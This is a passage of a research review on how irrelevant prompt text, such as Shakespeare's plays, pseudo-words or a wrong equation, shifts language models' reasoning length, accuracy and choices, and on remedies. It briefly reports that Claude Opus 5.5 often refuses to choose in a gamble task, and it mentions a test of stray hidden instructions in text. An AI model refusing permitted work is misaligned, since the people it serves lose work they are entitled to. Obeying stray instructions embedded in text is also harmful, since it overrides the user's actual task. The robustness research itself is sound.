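A model that reasons before it answers can also give a wrong answer because it stops reasoning too early. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, in front of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. All five models tested reasoned less and solved fewer problems.

| Model | Accuracy without and with Shakespeare (%) | Average reasoning tokens without and with Shakespeare |
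|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 / 67.8 | 28,771 / 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 / 67.0 | 9,240 / 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 / 64.0 | 24,180 / 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 / 80.3 | 23,090 / 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 / 70.8 | 29,615 / 23,380 |

The models mostly did less checking. With Shakespeare in the prompt, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer on easier problems only a little sooner, after 698 tokens instead of 797, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter.

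The plays made the model more likely to stop reasoning even when what it had already written was the same, so changes to its earlier reasoning can't fully explain why it stopped. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written with irrelevant text in the prompt, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones under different prompts. It finished its reasoning in 21% of cases with only the problem in the prompt, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Words that often introduce a check also became rarer. "Wait" appeared in 5% of the continuations instead of 11%.

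Irrelevant text also made the model report more confidence in the same work. The researchers asked it to rate partial solutions that it had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. It gave the highest rating to 41% of them when the plays were removed and to 85% when they were included. Higher confidence could make the model less likely to check its work, but the experiment does not show that it caused the early stop.

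These experiments change the prompt while holding the reasoning fixed, so they are better evidence of cause than a correlation between length and accuracy. But they don't show what happens inside the model. Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy much. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered GPQA questions, each after an unrelated problem, its reasoning was 74% shorter and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

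Meaningless text does not always shorten reasoning. Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words to MMLU-Pro prompts. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 2,041 to 1,631 tokens, but GPT-5.4's rose from 486 to 536. And many of the shifts they found occurred with reasoning off, when only the brief explanation in the reply could get shorter.

### Length alone

The Shakespeare results may depend little on the topic of the added text. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b solved 63.5% of the problems, compared with 64.0% with the plays, and Qwen3.5-27B solved 68.0%, compared with 67.8%.

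In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the relevant passage. They tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. It also fell when the researchers put all the relevant evidence directly before the question. Zhang and colleagues note that even whitespace can lower performance.

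Added text may change an answer by diluting the model's attention, as in the example with 10,000 tokens, but these results come from changing the input and don't identify the mechanism. Length also doesn't explain the effects of very short texts, such as ten tokens of pseudo-words or the wrong equation. If only length mattered, we would expect answers mostly to get worse, but in several models pseudo-words improved about as many answers as they made worse.

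### Answer types and default answers

Text that doesn't contain an answer can still make it more likely by suggesting what type of answer to give. When Niu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence before it saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the top continuations included "Spanish". "Spanish" appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the model had taken only the type of answer, the name of a language, from the added sentence.

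Here the added sentence helped, but the same process could cause class-based errors, in which an irrelevant cue suggests the wrong type of answer. A sentence about the currency of Russia might make "peso" more likely after the words about Argentina. The Argentina example is a single case, so it shows that the process is possible but not how common it is. Pseudo-words give few hints about the type of answer, whereas an equation clearly suggests numbers.

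A model may also fall back on a default answer when a prompt contains little information. GPT-3 leaned towards "Positive" when "N/A" replaced the film review, and PaLM 2 leaned towards yes in a similar test. If gibberish weakens the influence of a real question next to it, as the attention formula allows, the answer might shift towards such a default. To test this, a researcher could first ask for "A" or "B" after gibberish alone, then check whether adding gibberish to real questions shifts the answers towards the letter the model favoured.

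A default letter could affect a choice rate even when the researcher swaps the options. Suppose GPT-5.2 saves the poor 74% of the time on every question, and a string adds 1 to the log-odds of "A". It would then save them 89% of the time when they are Option A and 51% of the time when they are Option B. The average is 70%, a fall of four points, although the string didn't change the model's preference for the poor. Researchers can detect this by reporting the two orders separately.

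Defaulting to one letter can't fully explain the effect of the wrong equation. It would have pulled the rate of choosing the larger group towards 50%, but that rate rose from 80% to 93%.

### Guessing what kind of text this is

The remaining explanation is that a model infers what kind of document or speaker the odd text comes from, and answers accordingly. It could do so without explicitly reasoning about the source.

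There is little direct evidence for this. Rodionov and colleagues searched the reasoning of Qwen3-32B for references to the plays and found only a few brief ones, such as a guess that the problem came from a textbook and that the user had included some old data. The model called the plays irrelevant and went back to the mathematics. Its reasoning still became much shorter, so either the model made an inference that it did not write down, or the plays affected it in some other way. We can't tell which by reading the reasoning.

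The wrong equation may have led GPT-5.2 to treat the question as an arithmetic problem, since equations are typical of such problems. It would then compare four lives with five and save the five. This would explain why GPT-5.2 moved towards saving the larger group, and why its choices on age and gender hardly changed, since it was already choosing by number there. It would also explain why random characters had a weaker effect, if they had any. But this explanation is conjecture, based on one equation and one model, and it was easy to think of once the result was known.

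Another possible explanation is that the equation shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning. The model has two considerations to weigh when it chooses between rich and poor people, and if it stopped early, it might have settled on the simpler one, the number of lives. Comparing the length of its reasoning with and without the equation would help test this.

If the equation changes the choice because it contains arithmetic, a sum written in words should have as large an effect, and the numbers of people should appear more often in the model's reasoning. An irrelevant sentence associated with fairness, perhaps about a referee in a football match, should instead move the choice towards the poor. If that sentence also moved GPT-5.2 towards the larger group, arithmetic would probably not be the reason for the equation's effect.

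## Which models are more sensitive, and what reduces the effect?

There is no single ranking of models by sensitivity, because each research group chose its own models, tasks, added text and reasoning settings. When Zhang and colleagues put pseudo-words in front of exam questions, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest instability of eight models on three of the four benchmarks. When Rodionov and colleagues put Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad problems, the same model lost the most accuracy of the five models tested. Rankings also change between benchmarks within a single study. On the worst tenth of questions, GPT-5.4 lost the most points of any model on HLE (18.8) and the fewest on SimpleQA (7.4).

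| Source | Models | Decision | Added text | Reasoning | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blandfort and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B | Whom to save | Random characters or a wrong equation | On | Significant shifts between rich and poor in 0, 3 and 6 of 6 tests |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Four recent models | Gamble or sure payment | Sentences, in 31 versions of the prompt | Provider's default | Certainty equivalent varied by 0.907 credits for Claude Opus 5, at most 0.001 for the rest |
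| Zhang and colleagues | Eight models | Exam questions | 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words | Off or lowest | INS on MMLU-Pro from 2.4 (GPT-5.5) to 8.3 (Mistral Large 3) |
| Akimitsu | 38 models | Economics problems | A red herring | Model's default | From a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 27.3 |
| Rodionov and colleagues | Five reasoning models | Olympiad mathematics | 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | On | Losses from 2.5 points (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) to 9.8 (gpt-oss-120b) |
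| Batorski and colleagues | Four open models | Exam questions | Prompts found by search | Replies of up to 256 tokens | First option on GPQA from 63.9% (Llama-3.2-1B) to 99.7% (Qwen3.5-27B) |

The rows differ in several columns at once, so a larger number in the last column doesn't show that a model is more sensitive. For example, nonsense text caused no significant shift in whom DeepSeek V3.2 saved, but pseudo-words lowered the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro's SimpleQA score by 5.9 points. The two experiments used different model versions, tasks and reasoning settings, and any of these could explain the difference.

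A model's score can also be stable without being high. In Akimitsu's economics exam, the red herring hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's score, which was only average for the 38 models. The red herring also had little effect on Qwen3.7 Max, the most accurate model at 79%.

### Newer and larger models

The longest comparison across generations, by Mikaelson and colleagues, covers fifteen OpenAI models: three sizes (nano, mini and full) from each of GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. They offered each model a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 credits, and varied the answer format, the order of the options, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or separately. They ran the test both with and without telling the model to explain its thinking before answering, and kept built-in reasoning off throughout.

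The certainty equivalent mostly varied less with each new generation of models, both between repeated runs and between versions of the question. It also varied less in larger models than in smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5.4 nano and mini were exceptions to the trend across versions of the question, and GPT-5.6 mini varied more between repeated runs than GPT-5.4 mini did. The researchers have no explanation for these exceptions.

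Newer full-size models also came closer to always choosing the option with the higher average payoff. Their certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 credits for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The small models changed less steadily (10.02 for GPT-4.1 mini, 7.06 for GPT-5.4 nano), but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a credit of risk neutrality. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they were shown all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

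This series is only indirect evidence about gibberish, because none of the versions added an irrelevant sentence. It also used only one gamble with an easy calculation, and such a calculation can't settle whether to save four poor people or five rich ones. Newer models are not always steadier. Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the recent models, and Mikaelson and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 is even more cautious and very often refuses to choose.

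Progress on exam questions is less regular. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5 was about half as unstable as GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 was more unstable than either. GPT-5.4 breaks the trend here too, but this may be a coincidence, because the confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlap and the exceptions in the gambling series were smaller models.

The average loss of accuracy seems to have shrunk since earlier generations of models. The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures* describes a test by MIT researchers of 13 older models on school arithmetic. Irrelevant material such as Wikipedia entries and financial reports, filling up to 90% of the input window, cut the number of solved problems by 56% on average. In a separate test, 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words changed GPT-5.5's average by less than one point on every benchmark. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, since 10,000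 tokens may fill only a small part of a recent model's window.

Larger models are not generally less sensitive. A model that is better at interpreting prompts will also pick up more from text it should ignore. In the MIT test, performance dropped the most for the largest model, Mixtral. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports an inverse scaling law, in which larger models are less robust to stray instructions. Its test asks a model to polish a text of about 500 Chinese characters or extract information from it. The text also contains three natural-sounding hints to do something else, similar to leftovers from copying a web page. Larger models also copied random words more strongly in Kukreja and colleagues' experiments, and the largest model that Batorski and colleagues tested was the easiest to steer to the first option.

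### Different models change on different questions

Two models with similar instability are usually unstable on different questions. Zhang and colleagues measured how much pseudo-words in the prompt changed each model's accuracy on each MMLU-Pro question, then correlated these changes for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.02), and no pair showed a noticeable positive correlation, not even GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The average on SimpleQA was also 0.00.

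Sampling noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the researchers checked whether it could hide a real one. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the reliabilities of the two models' measured changes, a true correlation $\rho$ shows up as

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho\sqrt{R_i R_j}.$$

On MMLU-Pro, the square root is at least 0.75 for every pair, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.22 or more, far from what they found.

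They also compared lists of the most affected questions. For two lists $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard index is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two random lists of 50 questions, a tenth of the 500, would share about five, for an overlap of 5/95, or 0.05. The measured overlap averaged 0.09 for both the most improved and the most degraded questions, so two models typically share about eight of their 50. The small excess may come from questions that are close calls for many models. Answers to these questions are easy to shift in either direction, so they could raise the overlap without producing a correlation.

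A developer therefore can't use one model's test results for another. If pseudo-words spoil 50 of GPT-5.4's answers, only about 8 of those questions will be among the 50 where GPT-5.5 is most affected. Results may not carry over between versions of the same model either. In a test with locally run models, the correlation between Gemma's base version and its chat version was 0.01, so a developer would have to repeat the test after further training. The topics affected may be more consistent across models than the individual questions, but the evidence comes from only two models, GPT-5.2 and Llama, whose answers both shifted mainly on the topic of rich and poor people.

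### How training changes instability

Olmo 3 is useful for studying training because its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Zhang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 500 questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, with 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words in the prompt. They read the probability of the correct option directly, so sampling noise didn't affect the results.

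Instability appeared gradually during pretraining, as the model learned to answer the questions. It rose sharply at the start of midtraining, a later phase with more selective data, then fell and leveled off while accuracy kept improving. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changed accuracy slightly but made the model much more unstable. The next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, increased both accuracy and instability.

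Two other families show the same rise between the base model and the finished chat model. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in average | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B-it | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

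The extra instability took different forms in Qwen and Gemma. In Qwen, losses rose from about 2.4 points to 5.4 while gains fell from 1.4 to 0.9, so pseudo-words mostly did harm. In Gemma, gains and losses both rose and almost cancelled out. Gemma's loss on its worst tenth of questions was 40.7 points after post-training, up from 24.5, although average accuracy alone would suggest that the model had become slightly more robust.

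Part of the rise may come from post-training making models more confident. Suppose an added string moves the log-odds of the right option from +0.4 to −0.4. The probability falls by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. If post-training multiplies the log-odds by five, they go from +2 to −2, and the probability falls by 76 points, from 88% to 12%. The preferred answer flips in both cases, but the measured instability is almost four times as large in the second. Counting how often the preferred answer changes would separate greater confidence from greater sensitivity to the string. The prompt format could also contribute, because the chat models used their own templates, while base models without one used a generic template.

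The training data may also matter. Three versions of Olmo 3 started midtraining from the same checkpoint, which had an INS of 5.0 and answered at chance level. INS rose to 6.5 with data centered on general text and question answering, but only to 5.2 with code, mathematics and worked reasoning. Both mixtures improved accuracy by about 18 to 20 points. The final mixture, which balanced the two kinds of data, had the highest accuracy and the highest INS (6.9). Zhang and colleagues call these comparisons observational, and they include only one model per mixture.

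### What reasoning improves, and its cost

Reasoning is the best-tested remedy. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the MMLU-Pro questions at four levels of reasoning effort. The table shows accuracy in percent and average output length (reasoning plus reply) for prompts without added text.

| Effort | GPT-5.4 accuracy | GPT-5.4 output tokens | GPT-5.5 accuracy | GPT-5.5 output tokens |
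|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 142 | 80.2 | 123 |
| Low | 87.9 | 268 | 89.2 | 245 |
| Medium | 88.8 | 438 | 89.6 | 390 |
| High | 89.5 | 624 | 90.1 | 634 |

Low reasoning effort sharply reduced both INS and WTD for GPT-5.4 and largely closed its gap with GPT-5.5, but it also roughly doubled the length of the output. Going from medium to high effort lengthened the output by another 40% to 60% without lowering WTD for either model, and some questions still lost a lot of accuracy. When the researchers inspected GPT-5.4's errors at high effort, calculation mistakes had largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

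GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so it was told to think step by step. Each cell shows the figure without that instruction first, then with it. INS and WTD are in percentage points, and the reply lengths are for questions that have pseudo-words in front of them.

| Benchmark | INS | WTD | Reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 / 1.3 | 19.7 / 6.4 | 326 / 536 |
| GPQA | 5.6 / 2.3 | 22.7 / 3.7 | 620 / 925 |
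| HLE | 1.0 / 0.8 | 5.4 / 4.8 | 1,187 / 1,497 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 / 1.7 | 11.8 / 7.6 | 132 / 248 |

On MMLU-Pro, the instruction removed about two thirds of the instability but made replies 64% longer. On SimpleQA, it helped less and made replies 88% longer. The smaller benefit makes sense, because a model can check a sum by working through it, but it can't work out which football team came second if it doesn't remember. The HLE figures are hard to interpret, since GPT-4.1 answered fewer than 5% of its questions correctly with or without the instruction.

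Reasoning also reduced the effect of irrelevant sentences on life-saving choices. The effect fell most for Llama. Averaged over the four sentences Blandfort and colleagues used, the shift in log-odds also fell from 0.71 to 0.18 for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 0.33 to 0.19 for GPT-5.2. No such comparison exists for random characters or the wrong equation.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models chose between gambles, using three pairs of options. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like someone who maximizes the average payoff (their choices correlated with that person's at 0.86 to 1), and the order of the options hardly affected them. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. Their choices changed with the order of the options, with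 a request for an explanation, and with whether the question described gains or losses.

Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the differences between them. Ge and colleagues fitted a model of choice in which a parameter $\beta$ measures decisiveness, from nearly random choices near 0 to nearly fixed ones at 1,000. When choosing between losses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a $\beta$ of 0.01, compared with 403 for the related model trained in mathematics. A more decisive model makes fewer close choices that an irrelevant sentence could change.

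But a model with this training also tends to write out a calculation before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the reasoning. The advantage also depended on how easy the calculation was. When a list of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, the $\beta$ of the mathematical Qwen fell from 403 to 0.82, though the larger Qwen3-30B-Thinking stayed decisive. Most models came closer to maximizing the average payoff when asked for one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that improvement. The study didn't add irrelevant text, so it is only indirect evidence that reasoning would protect choices between gambles from the effects of gibberish.

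### Where reasoning falls short

In several experiments, the effect persisted even when models reasoned. Llama reasoned step by step in all six tests of nonsense text involving rich and poor people, and its choices shifted significantly in every one. Claude Opus 5 used its provider's default reasoning setting and was still the least stable of four models on gambles.

Reasoning gave no detectable protection against the red herring in Akimitsu's exam either. But only five models had no reasoning mode, so the benefit could be anywhere from zero to about nine points. Reasoning looks somewhat more helpful when the loss is measured as a share of correct answers. Models that reason by default lost 17% of theirs, compared with 31% for models with no reasoning mode. The groups also differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that reasoning caused the smaller loss.

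Asking for a full explanation in that exam didn't detectably reduce the damage either. It did raise overall accuracy, and the cost per correct answer rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents.

Reasoning can strengthen the effect of some text. With reasoning on, the models that Blandfort and colleagues tested paid less attention to the user's wishes and emotions when deciding whom to save. But the effect of placing three sample decisions before the question increased by 223%, and by 251% on BBQ, because reasoning let the models work out a rule from the examples.

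A likely explanation is that reasoning corrects errors in carrying out a task better than errors about what the task is. A model that writes out 11 + 9 has a second chance to get 20. But if irrelevant text has led it to include a past expense in the calculation, more steps just carry that mistake through to the answer. Irrelevant text can also shorten the reasoning, as Rodionov and colleagues found, and so make it less effective.

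### Removing the irrelevant text

The most direct remedy is to delete the text. The Decoder recommends giving a model only the information it needs and splitting unrelated tasks into separate conversations. The results of Zhang and colleagues support splitting tasks, since earlier questions and answers in the same conversation caused more instability than any other kind of text they tried. Starting a new conversation has no drawback unless the model needs information from the old one.

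An agent can't start afresh at every step, so a developer has to filter its context instead, which is harder. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tests whether filtering helps by removing misleading passages or by shortening the input. The researchers removed only the hard distractors in one version and only the weaker ones in another, and removing the first 80,000 tokens produced similar gains in both. To measure the effect of length alone, they also shortened the context from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 while keeping the share of hard distractors fixed. They conclude that the gains from partial filtering come largely from the shorter context.

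A crude filter that discards obviously irrelevant text may help developers as much as a sophisticated one, at least at first. But GPT-5.5's losses on its worst questions levelled off after 100 tokens of pseudo-words, so cutting 10,000 irrelevant tokens to 100 would do little for those questions. A filter also takes time to run and may delete something the model needs, which could be worse than leaving the irrelevant text in.

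### Training on distractors

Training can also make a model less sensitive to irrelevant text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested its model on factual questions after four worked examples, with and without documents. The documents for the test question did not contain the answer. Adding documents lowered the score by 30% to 40%, so a score of 50 would have fallen to between 30 and 35. After training on question-and-answer examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%, so a score of 50 would have fallen to 45.

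That is a large improvement, but the training examples resembled the test, so it may not extend to random characters or to a choice between groups of people. The original drop may also have been specific to this prompt. The documents in the four worked examples did support their answers, so the model may have learned to look for the last answer in the documents too.

A model trained on distractors could learn to ignore everything except the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes training data that should discourage this. Some examples contain only a question, and others add a helpful hint, a distractor, or both. A model that ignored all added text would miss the hints. The distractors include random documents and chats as well as harder ones. They come from different sources than the test, so a model can't do well by memorizing them. This remedy requires training the model, so someone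 who only sends prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

### Averaging over several answers

Another possible remedy is to ask the question several times with different irrelevant text and combine the answers. There seems to be no published test of this, and existing results give reasons to doubt that it would work. INS is calculated from an average over ten texts, so it measures the instability that remains after averaging.

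Taking a majority vote over several answers would reduce the effect of irrelevant text on questions the model usually gets right, but could increase it where accuracy is near 50%. Suppose a model answers a question with two options five times, and the majority decides. If irrelevant text lowers the accuracy of a single answer from 95% to 85%, the vote's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 97.3%, a loss of less than three points instead of ten. But if the text lowers single-answer accuracy from 60% to 40%, the vote's accuracy falls from 68% to 32%, a loss of more than 36 points instead of 20. Voting also takes five times as much computation, because the model has to read the whole context and answer five times.

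Voting across repeated answers can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Akimitsu ran each problem five times and found that the red herring made reasoning models slightly less consistent in their answers and models with no reasoning mode slightly more consistent. Both effects were under two points on a 100-point scale, but they suggest that repeating a problem would expose fewer of the errors in models without reasoning.

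Asking a second model may work better, because irrelevant text changes different models' answers on different questions. If it spoils 4% of each model's answers independently, it spoils both answers on only about 0.16% of questions. When it spoils only one, the two models will usually disagree, which gives a person reason to check. Using a second model doubles the number of calls and doesn't catch mistakes that both models would make anyway. It is less useful for a choice between rich and poor people, where two models may disagree simply because they have different preferences.
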